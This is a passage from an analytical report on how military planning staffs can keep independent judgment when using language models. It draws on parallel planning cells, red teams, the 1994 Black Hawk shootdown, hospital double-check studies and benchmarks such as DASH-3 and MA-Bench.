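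| Answers to either cell's factual questions | The other cell's requests to the model |

Summaries and problem statements are the easiest model outputs to overlook because they look like background. If the intelligence section has already used a model to assess the enemy, the cell working without the model needs the reports behind that assessment and time to read them. The commander should write the initial guidance before reading any model output, since that guidance could carry the model's idea into both cells. Higher headquarters may also have drafted its order with a model. The cell still has to carry out the order, but it can question its assumptions.

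The cells need separate rooms and folders, and one officer who has seen neither plan should pass new reports to both at the same time. Specialists are harder to separate. If the only engineer advises both cells, the engineer should answer questions about load limits or crossing times without mentioning what the other cell is considering. Both cells will also share any mistake the engineer makes.

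The two cells should work separately from the time the order arrives until each has written a COA, its main assumptions and the dangers that most concern it. The separation ends before the wargame so that the staff can test both plans. In a brigade with eight hours to plan, the cells might work separately for three hours and spend one hour exchanging and comparing plans, leaving four for the wargame, the decision and the order. A headquarters with 24 hours could allow eight hours for separate work and two for the comparison.

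Both cells hand their plans to the chief of staff at the same time, and nobody edits those copies afterwards. Each cell then reads the other's plan and lists the dangers it had missed and those it thinks the other cell missed. The lists and the original copies make it harder for a plan to disappear the way the students' ideas did. The staff can compare the two plans the way it compares any set of COAs.

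A danger that only one cell found should stay on the list until somebody gives a specific reason to remove it. Most officers may have missed it, so a vote would tend to remove the warnings that the second cell exists to provide. The chief of staff can settle factual disputes, such as how long a convoy needs to clear a road. The commander decides which plan to use and which risks to accept. Nobody should ask the model to break a tie, because that gives an extra vote to the cell that used it. Some of the groups that Chiang and colleagues studied did ask the model to break ties.

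The commander will usually do better to choose one cell's plan and revise it to address the other cell's warnings than to combine half of each, because the parts of a merged plan can conflict.

### Red teams, devil's advocates and Team B

Militaries and intelligence agencies organized disagreement long before language models existed. A red team challenges a plan, often by playing the enemy. It can find weaknesses that the planners are too committed to see, and it needs fewer people than a second planning effort. But it starts from the existing plan, so it may never consider options the plan left out, such as an attack in the south.

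The argument for red teams rests mainly on experience and case histories, one of which also shows how a red team can become a formality. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, retired Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organizers refloated the ships and later restricted what his force could do, and he gave up the command in protest. They had reasons to continue, since thousands of troops still had training to complete, but the exercise could no longer show whether the original plan would have survived.

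A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a position. Experiments have found that this can improve group decisions, but dissent is more persuasive when the speaker believes it, and people in the role may worry about whether the group will accept them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to a language model instead. They tested several versions in 120 groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Each version challenged either another AI's recommendation or the group's majority, either with opening questions only or throughout the discussion.

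Only the version that challenged the AI's recommendation throughout significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 on a standardized scale. The confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.269, so the gain could be close to zero. Groups with this version performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Since models share many of their errors, a critic built on the same model as the planner could be least likely to flag errors that both make.

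Team B is the closest historical precedent for a second cell. In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts use the agency's intelligence to write competing assessments of Soviet strategic forces. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Moscow's ambitions. Its members had largely held such views before they started. The panel suggested that the lack of evidence for one new Soviet submarine-detection system might mean it was already in service, and several of the panel's claims about weapons later proved exaggerated. The dispute was leaked to the press, and opponents of détente used it to argue their case.

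Defenders reply that the exercise exposed assumptions the CIA had stopped questioning. But independence from the CIA's analysts was not enough, because the panel's members shared a strong prior view and so probably many errors. The separate panels on air defense and missile accuracy, which dealt with narrower technical questions, were much less controversial. This is a reason for a headquarters to choose the parallel cell by rota or by lot, not from officers known to dislike the model, and to give that cell the same mission as everyone else instead of asking it to prove the model wrong.

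### Costs, and where a second cell is worth them

The cell itself may take less staff time than expected. In a brigade staff of 14 with eight hours to plan, three officers working apart for three hours use 9 of 112 officer-hours, or 8%. Having the whole staff then compare the plans for an hour would use another 14 officer-hours and an eighth of the planning time. A headquarters could reduce the officer-hours by having only the two cell leaders, the chief of staff and the affected specialists attend.

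Dividing expertise between the cells is a bigger problem, because a brigade may have only one experienced planner for artillery or supply. The cell with the model can make up for missing specialists more easily than a small cell without it, so it makes sense to put more of the specialists in the cell without the model. In the Army college's trial of mission analysis, two officers with AI agents covered much of what 14 officers produced mostly by hand. The cell with the model still needs enough expertise to check the model's output.

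The second plan may also be weaker. In the student experiment, teams without AI scored about half a point lower than teams that had it while collecting ideas. A weak plan can still provide useful warnings if its errors are different. When the cells miss a danger with different probabilities, p and q, the formula becomes

probability that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose the cell with the model misses 30% of dangers, the human cell misses 50%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. Both cells would then miss a given danger about 20% of the time. If two cells shared a model and each missed 30%, with a correlation of 0.8, both would miss it about 26% of the time. But the human cell may also raise more false alarms, which take time to check and could lead the commander to ignore the cell.

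Corps and division headquarters are best able to staff a parallel cell, since they usually have more planners and more time. They should save it for decisions that are hard to reverse and that many units depend on, such as where to cross a major river or when to commit the reserve. A brigade with 72 hours to plan could form a cell of two or three officers for its main attack. With 24 hours, it might use one only to choose the main effort. A battalion with a handful of planners would lose too much expertise by splitting them, as would any headquarters with only two hours to plan. It would be more realistic for their planners to write private notes before opening the model's draft. A division could also avoid splitting its own staff by asking the staff of a brigade in reserve to plan without the model.

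Exercises can show whether the cell is worth having. Suppose instructors plant 20 dangers across several scenarios and each cell misses six, so p is 0.3. If the cells share five of those misses, both have missed 25% of the dangers, and r is (0.25 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.76. If they share only two, r is about 0.05. Twenty dangers give only a rough estimate, but a division that kept finding values near 0.76 could put those three officers to better use.

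## How required independent judgment gets skipped or becomes a formality

A staff may draft carefully without the model during an exercise, while instructors watch, but put little care into it six months later. The rule can stay in the unit's procedures and drafts can keep arriving on time even after officers have stopped thinking the problem through for themselves. No published study appears to have followed a planning staff through such a decline, but accident investigators and hospital researchers have documented similar ones.

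### How a draft loses its purpose

Staff can start to neglect their own drafts because the model is usually right. Suppose its plan is sound on nine missions out of ten, and the staff's own draft exposes the fault in a third of the rest. The draft then changes the outcome once in 30 missions on average. At 45 minutes a draft, the headquarters spends 22.5 hours for every bad plan it avoids. That could be well worth the time, but officers lose 45 minutes on every mission and rarely see the benefit. A staff that plans 20 missions has a 51% chance of never seeing it.

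An order arrives late, and the chief of staff accepts half a page instead of a full sketch. The mission goes well, so half a page becomes normal, and the next hurried staff hands in two lines. Eventually an officer asks the model for a plan and rewords its answer as the staff's own, or writes the sketch after the order has gone out so that the file is complete. People can fail to follow the procedure even under supervision, as six physicians did in the trial with a language model.

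A headquarters can stop getting independent drafts in three ways, which leave the commander knowing very different things.

| | What happens | What the commander knows |
|---|---|---|
| Open waiver | The commander decides to go without a staff draft and says so | The plan started from the model's draft |
| Quiet evasion | Officers skip the draft and don't mention it | Nothing, unless somebody looks for the file |
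| Outward compliance | Officers file a token draft, a copy of the model's plan, or one written afterwards | A draft exists, and it may seem to confirm the model's plan |

Complying only outwardly is the most misleading way to skip independent judgment, because the commander may mistake a copy of the model's plan for a second opinion. Openly waiving the requirement may be sensible when there is only an hour to plan.

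### Practical drift and the 1994 shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Controllers on an AWACS radar plane were responsible for both flights. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributed the accident partly to "practical drift", "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", and concluded that the people involved had behaved as one would expect. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* explains that rules are general and fixed while the work is local and keeps changing, so people develop workarounds that gradually become the normal way to do the job.

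*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes a sequence of events that includes something close to all three kinds of lapse. The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town near the edge of the zone. This was an open waiver, but nobody told the fighter pilots about it, and they believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area.

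The AWACS controllers were supposed to hand each aircraft over to a colleague when it entered the zone. They didn't do this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers seemed like wasted effort. The controllers had no written guidance on helicopters and weren't hiding anything, but the effect was the same as if they had quietly evaded the requirement. That day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for the zone didn't know they were there.

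The final check was a visual identification. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as confirmation. The wingman had not identified the aircraft, and he later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

Because new AWACS crews might not know local practice, the Air Force had put experienced instructors on board to watch them. At the time, one instructor was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and nap.

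Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers normally didn't hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. This makes drift a better explanation of the missing handover, because the shortcut was routine before the terminal failed. But drift doesn't explain the whole accident. Investigators reportedly identified more than 130 mistakes, and the pilots had been poorly trained to recognize Army helicopters.

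The shortcut with handovers seemed safe because helicopters usually stayed near the border. Officers in a brigade could likewise think it safe to stop drafting their own plans if a model plans familiar attacks well. They may then find out what they have lost only on an unfamiliar mission.

### Independent and primed double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as by holding up a bottle and stating the dose. A planning staff that reads the model's plan before drafting its own is doing a primed check.

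*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses checked 36 independently (1.0%), did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and did an incomplete check or none on 231 (6.5%). A manager who counted completed checks would have found over 90% compliance, even though nurses almost never checked independently as the rule required.

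The mandatory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. Only 36 checks were independent, so the result applies mainly to primed checks and is very weak evidence about independent ones. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

The hospital left double checks optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 26%. Errors were less likely with these checks (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Independence can't explain this, because independent checks were almost as rare here, at 1.7% (Patient Safety Solutions, *More Caution on Double Checks*, 2020). Nurses who choose to check may pay more attention while checking, or they may already be more careful or less busy. If attention is the reason, officers who see the point of a first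 draft will get more from it than officers who write one only because they have to.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards, where a rule requiring two signatures had produced primed checks that were "performative at best". Nurses lacked time and colleagues, and many saw no purpose in repeating a check on a familiar patient. One nurse, whose patient's dose hadn't changed for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A planner whose model has produced three sound river crossings in a row could easily reason the same way.

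A genuine check by a second person can catch errors. Patient Safety Solutions describes an experiment by Douglass and colleagues that randomly assigned emergency nurses to work with or without a second checker on a simulated patient. A second checker raised detection of a planted dosing error from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. However, some second nurses talked the first out of acting on a real error, and they tended to be older and more experienced. Similarly, a captain whose draft contradicts the model's plan may give way to a colonel who likes that plan.

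### Reviews that reportedly took 20 seconds

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had barely checked the people an AI system marked as targets in Gaza. His report relied on six officers. The system, Lavender, scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate, but that they spent just seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man (Fortune, 2024). One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

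The Israeli military denies that it used the system this way. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the military rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools are part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The Conversation quotes the military's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Fortune could not verify the accounts of the officers, whom Abraham did not name.

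The two accounts differ partly because the military is describing what its analysts must do, while the officers are recounting what they say they did. The hospital study shows how far practice can depart from requirements, but its researchers had observers in the room. For Gaza, there are only six unnamed witnesses and an official denial, which is not enough to establish how most reviews went.

If the officers' figures are right, a reviewer who approves 36 names a day spends 12 minutes on them in total, and three or four of those people are not militants. Confirming that each person is a man would rarely reveal these mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue would explain such hurried reviews. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also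 links the short reviews to how quickly the system generated targets.

A staff choosing a course of action makes one large decision, so it faces less of this pressure. The danger is greater when a staff must make the many small decisions in an order, or when software produces hundreds of solutions an hour, as in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment. Requiring an independent judgment on every item would probably produce the kind of approval the officers described.

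### Incentives to skip the draft, or to hide reliance

A late order is easy to notice, but no one can identify a bad plan that was prevented by having officers draft their own first. Extra effort also makes people less willing to use a tool. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, although professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate more of it. This is his opinion, and participants in the 2021 experiment on forcing functions rated the slower designs only slightly lower. Officers can't easily abandon their headquarters' official model, but they may be able to use a different one that gives advice without requiring their own judgment first.

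A commander could respond by tracking how much each officer relies on the model, but officers may then change how they use it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort images. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer after the AI's recommendation.

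When their reliance on the AI was visible, workers switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They didn't get better at choosing when to follow the AI.

The workers did this even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them only on expected accuracy. Their worry was realistic, because when some of them later rated other workers, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate people. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record didn't help.

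Almog notes that concern about appearances could in principle also make people rely more on AI, since heavy use can signal adaptability. An army that praises officers for adopting AI might therefore see them accept more of the model's plan when the commander is watching. The behavior of freelancers sorting images for $10 is weak evidence of which effect would dominate in a headquarters. In either case, the record would partly reflect how officers want to look.

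Officers can also lower their recorded reliance without thinking any harder. If the record measures how much they change their answer after seeing the model's plan, they can consult another model first and write a "first answer" that already resembles that plan. A headquarters should keep these records out of officers' evaluations and use them to study the procedure. Almog's results suggest that officers may not believe a promise to do this, so it would be safer to remove names before the commander sees the figures.

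### Making sure a draft comes first

A time stamp shows when somebody saved a file, but not who came up with its contents. Officers can meet the requirement with two vague lines, last month's sketch or text from a chatbot on a private phone. No study appears to have tested time stamps on planning drafts, and the two-signature rule on the English wards is a reason to expect little from a stamp alone. It is more useful to record when the order arrived, when the staff saved their draft and when anyone first opened the model's draft. These records would reveal a staff draft saved after the model's was opened, and a full page saved four minutes after the order arrived would be worth asking about.

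Software can go further and hide the model's plan until the staff submits its own. The evidence for this is stronger, because software also controlled when people saw the advice in the online experiments where answering first reduced overreliance. But those participants had little reason to look for advice elsewhere, while a hurried officer could submit an empty page or use another model.

Delaying access to a language model may achieve little if planners don't have to draft their own plan first. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which organizers discouraged a team from using a language model at the outset. The team asked the model for a solution as soon as it was allowed, and received a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, yet one still said,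 "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they mention no requirement that the team write its own plan before using the model.

The software should therefore ask for specific answers, such as where the main effort goes, what would trigger committing the reserve and what could make the plan fail. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends hospital systems in which each nurse enters a calculation separately and the software flags any difference. The software also has to work reliably. On the English wards, nurses faced broken printers and unreadable barcodes, and one said she would override the scanner and sign off by hand to avoid delaying care. If a slow network keeps the model's plan locked after the staff has submitted its draft, officers will learn to get around the lock, and may keep doing so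 even when the network is fast.

### Testing whether officers did the thinking

Instructors can plant errors in a model's draft during an exercise and see which ones the staff catches. This also counters the original cause of the decline, because officers' own drafts help them find real faults far more often than on normal missions. The experiment with emergency nurses shows that planted errors can be used to compare how many errors different procedures catch, but they haven't been shown to keep staffs drafting afterwards. Officers can also learn, from experience or from the previous group, which errors instructors tend to plant, and then look for those instead of judging the plan.

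Catching planted errors doesn't prove that people followed the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with eight planted hazards, hospital staff detected or avoided a median of six hazards but performed a median of one of seven double-check steps. A planning exercise should record both the errors found and whether planners wrote their own draft before seeing the AI's. Planting errors in real operations would be reckless, since a planted error could reach the final order.

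Spot audits cover ordinary missions. Zhao and colleagues reviewed four attempts to make nurses double-check more often, and the reported success differed sharply.

| What the hospital did | How it measured checks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-signature stickers, training and posters | Patient records | 35% | 72% |
| Retraining and a written procedure | Covert observation of nurses | 79% | 5% |
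| Check built into an existing pause before procedures, with reminders and feedback | Tracking during the project | 0% | 90% |
| Mandatory check with barcodes and inspections | Inspections and records | Not reported | 100% |

The hospital that observed nurses covertly got by far the worst result. The hospitals and their checks differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but a headquarters that audits only files should expect the audits to make compliance look better than it is. Nurses in that hospital often couldn't find a free colleague to check their calculation, a problem that retraining would not fix. The project that raised checks from 0% to 90% added them to a pause the team already took, and the checks caught four pump-programming errors. A headquarters could likewise give the staff's draft a fixed place in the planning timeline and make sure officers have time to write it.

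Commanders also can't rely on what they happen to see. Before the 1994 shootdown, the task force commander regularly flew as a passenger on the helicopters and attended briefings for F-16 pilots, who received the helicopters' schedules. He assumed the F-15 pilots received them too, but they didn't. Auditors should therefore choose missions at random and ask an officer to explain the draft soon after submitting it, without the model on the screen. An officer could still rehearse an explanation of a copied plan. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of audit. To avoid the effect Almog found, the auditor should ask whether the draft was the officer's own work, not how much of it survived.

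### Requiring fewer drafts, and waiving them openly

Officers are more likely to take a requirement for independent judgment seriously if it applies only to major decisions. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* argues for keeping independent checks but using them judiciously. Patient Safety Solutions likewise recommends them only for a few high-risk medicines and situations. It suspects that checks became perfunctory in the hospital Westbrook studied because policy required them for 69% of doses. The case for selective checks rests mainly on expert judgment, and *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors.

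One survey, however, is a reason for caution about limiting the rule, though a weak argument against it. According to *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug, with a wide confidence interval of 2.1 to 18.6. Units that checked nothing did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if narrower checking causes the errors. Units with more errors may have responded by introducing checks on dangerous drugs, or some units may report their errors more fully.

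If a rule requires independent judgment only for major decisions, staffs can avoid it by calling a major decision minor. They can also let small decisions settle a large one, for instance by accepting the model's positions for fuel and bridging equipment until only a northern attack is possible. The commander should list the protected decisions beforehand, such as the main effort, the use of the reserve and any major river crossing. Officers should make these decisions before accepting the model's recommendations on smaller ones.

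For missions with no time even for this, the commander can sign a waiver. No study appears to have tested signed waivers for planning drafts, and signatures easily become routine. A commander might sign several in advance, or issue one for a whole exercise and forget to withdraw it. Each waiver should cover a single mission, give a reason and name the officer who will check the model's assumptions instead. If most missions get a waiver, the headquarters should shorten the required draft or acknowledge that it has dropped the rule.

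The exception for the Black Hawks was also official, but the fighter pilots had never heard of it. A waiver should therefore go to everyone who might assume the staff had drafted its own plan. One sentence in the order would be enough to tell the battalions that the COA came from the model and that no officer had drafted an alternative. A battalion commander who doubts the route would then have good reason to question it.

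## When the model's plans are better than the staff's

A commander who waives the staff's draft may get a better plan sooner. If a model usually plans better than the staff, officers who insist on their own judgment will sometimes replace a good plan with a worse one, and soldiers will suffer for it. Whether a staff should defer depends on how much better the model is and on how well officers can tell which plan is right when theirs differs from the model's.

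### The case for deferring

The best figures for the model come from DASH-3, a US Air Force experiment held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Operators from the US, Canada and the UK competed against software tools from six companies and one Air Force team. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy vessel. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools generated courses of action (COAs) in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their COAs met that standard.

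At face value, a staff that used its own COA instead of the tool's would raise its risk of starting with an unworkable plan from 3% to 52%. In experiments, human-first sequencing and cognitive forcing functions have usually changed overall accuracy by a few percentage points, far less than this 49-point difference.

The conditions that made the task hard for people are also common in war, where officers often face unfamiliar problems with too little time. Both sides in DASH-3 received about 20 pages of briefing material. Breaking Defense reports that people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything.

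But the comparison was harder on the people than much staff planning is. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside their normal training and gave them one hour. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. The company whose tool reached 97% had standardized the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents into a form the tool could use. A brigade that receives a late order and conflicting reports would have to find time for that work.

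The 97% also belongs to the best of several tools, and the published accounts don't give the others' scores. The winner of such a contest has usually had some luck, so it would probably do a little worse next time. The 97% doesn't show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud, because the organizers of DASH-3 added weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures. In DASH-2, a tool had proposed an infrared weapon despite cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

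A plan rated viable can still fail against an enemy who reacts to it. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes the rating as essentially a judgment of whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. One participant called some of the tools' output "about 80% solutions", a starting point that people still had to finish. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. Generating COAs is only one of the 13 steps his team counts in producing an executable plan.

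DASH-3 makes it plausible that good software beats hurried nonspecialists on well-defined tactical problems with clean data. It does not estimate how software would compare with a brigade staff deciding where to attack. In a follow-up experiment in May 2026 that linked three kinds of tool, an air battle manager said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed, and he gave no figures for the quality of the plans.

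### What models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the step before course of action (COA) development. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which has a Defense Department contract to build planning software called Thunderforge. The company advertises 36% faster planning in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. A benchmark on which plain language models do badly could help the company sell software built around such models. However, the researchers released the documents, the prompts and every graded answer, so others can check the results.

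The models wrote analyses of up to 3,000 words on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Experts had written 1,257 pass/fail requirements, which included specific mistakes to avoid. Another language model graded the answers. On a test sample, it agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78% of verdicts.

The best of the twenty models got 62% of the items right, counting avoided mistakes as correct. It met 59% of the positive requirements, the things an analysis should contain. The next figures combine sixteen of the models.

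| Positive requirement | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Stated outright in one document | 58% |
| Assembled from several facts | 49% |
| Inferred, and not stated anywhere | 33% |
| Any requirement about constraints | 72% |
| Any requirement about decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Any requirement about information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

About 60% of the failures on positive requirements were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. A keyword search sorted the failures and left 28% of them unclassified, so the true share of omissions may be higher.

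In a crisis set in Cuba, for example, one document listed seven governments that had offered help or would take in refugees. One of Claude Opus 5's analyses cited that passage three times but called the governments only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong, but the staff would have needed the names to call the embassies.

An officer reviewing a draft usually checks whether each sentence is true. This can catch a wrong travel time, but no sentence prompts the officer to think of a missing task, and the draft seems complete without it. The gap is easier to find if the officer has already listed the tasks and can look for each one in the draft.

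An independent list therefore lets a weaker staff improve on a stronger model. Suppose the model covers 59% of what an analysis should contain, and a quick staff list covers 30%. If they miss things independently, the combined list covers 1 − 0.41 × 0.70, or 71%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, it covers about 65%. The staff can add to the analysis without being right more often than the model, because officers can check each addition against the order and drop it if it doesn't belong. If the staff only has time for a short list, the list should cover the decisions the situation will force on the commander and the information those decisions need, since models do worst there.

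The staff could also ask the model for several analyses and merge them. Another of Claude Opus 5's analyses of the Cuban crisis, for example, named all seven governments. Merging would probably help less with inferred judgments, which were the hardest items for every model. Ordinary checking remains useful for errors of fact, since models made 44% of the mistakes that the graders looked for in their lists of known facts. Such an error leaves a wrong sentence in the analysis, which someone can catch by comparing it with the source.

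The US Naval War College tried a similar separation in Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that analysts kept an AI system's findings apart from their own and then compared the two. They also warn that such tools can struggle to recognize which player decisions matter.

MA-Bench doesn't show that a staff would do better than the models. Planners graded the models' work but wrote no analyses of their own, partly because an analysis takes a planning team a week or more. A brigade staff with two hours might satisfy fewer than 59% of the requirements. The word limit also caused some of the models' omissions. Removing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from about 0.49 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. No experiment appears to have tested whether planners who write a list first catch more omissions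 than planners who only review the model's draft.

### When comparing plans beats deferring

A list can simply grow, but a commander can carry out only one COA. Suppose that a plan is either right or wrong. The model is right with probability a and the staff with probability h, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, the staff compares the two plans and picks the right one with probability d. When both are wrong, comparing them doesn't help. A staff that compares plans ends up with a right one with probability

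a × h + d × [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

The first term covers cases in which both are right, and the square brackets cover cases in which only one is. A staff that always defers is right with probability a. Comparing therefore beats deferring only if

d > a × (1 − h) / [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

With a = 0.9 and h = 0.6, 100 missions would divide up as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
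|---|---|---|
| Staff right | 54 | 6 |
| Staff wrong | 36 | 4 |

Deferring to the model gives the commander 90 right plans. The model is right in 36 of the 42 cases where only one side is right, so officers who always chose its plan would settle 86% of those cases correctly. Officers must exceed that rate to do better than deferring, which is why the formula gives the same figure. If they settle 70% of the 42 cases correctly, they get 83 right plans, about seven fewer than by deferring, and if they settle 95% correctly, they get 94.

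| Model right | Staff right | Disagreements the staff must settle correctly | Most that comparing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 24 points |
| 80% | 60% | 73% | 12 points |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 6 points |
| 90% | 40% | 93% | 4 points |
| 97% | 48% | 97% | 1.4 points |

When the staff's and the model's plans are equally good, any ability to tell right plans from wrong ones helps. With the DASH-3 percentages in the last row, even perfect judgment would add only 1.4 points. A commander who believed those percentages applied to the headquarters' own work should defer to the model. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, and the formula gives how accurate that judgment has to be.

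Officers can improve their odds by overruling the model rarely. If they catch three of its ten bad plans, they do better than they would by always following the model only if they reject fewer than three of the 36 good plans it produces when their own plan is wrong. One way to keep such rejections rare is to let officers overrule the model only when they can name a fault that a colleague can check.

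The formula treats every wrong plan as equally harmful. If wrongly following the model does six times as much damage as wrongly rejecting it, the six cases in which only the staff is right matter as much as the 36 in which only the model is right, so the threshold falls from 86% to 50%. A ratio that high could apply to a river crossing that the enemy has prepared for, but hardly to a road timing that is off by ten minutes.

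The formula makes other assumptions that matter. Several plans may work, so the staff and the model can disagree when both are right, and the choice then makes no difference. The formula also ignores that comparing two bad plans may lead someone to a good third one, and that comparing takes time, which is a reason for deferring to the model.

The model's errors and the staff's are also unlikely to be independent. As with two planning cells, a positive correlation means that the model and the staff are more often right or wrong together, so there are fewer cases in which only one is right. For a = 0.9 and h = 0.6, the formula used for the cells gives the following results.

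| Correlation | Cases in which only one is right | Share the staff must settle correctly | Most that comparing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 48% | 81% | 8.9 points |
| 0 | 42% | 86% | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 36% | 92% | 3.1 points |
| 0.4 | 30% | over 99% | 0.1 points |

When the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the staff is almost never right when the model is wrong. If the two are equally skilled, the threshold stays at 50% whatever the correlation, but a higher correlation leaves fewer useful disagreements. Reading the model's draft first probably raises the correlation, because officers adopt some of its mistakes. The staff then still spends time on the review but is less likely to find the model's mistakes.

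### People who could overrule a better AI

In experiments, people have often failed to improve on an AI that was better than they were. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Most of its comparisons are between people working with AI and whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

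| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
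| With AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

AI helped people on average, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, they would have done even better by leaving the task to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

A study by Cabrera and others illustrates this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. If their errors were independent, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but needed to settle 69% correctly to match its accuracy. In classifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. On the same assumption, people settled about 86% of disagreements correctly and needed only 61% to match their own unaided accuracy. These calculations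 are rough because the errors were probably not independent.

If planners resemble these participants, staffs that plan worse than their model will tend to have both a low h and a low d. The staffs that could gain most from the model's plans would then also be the least able to tell when one is wrong.

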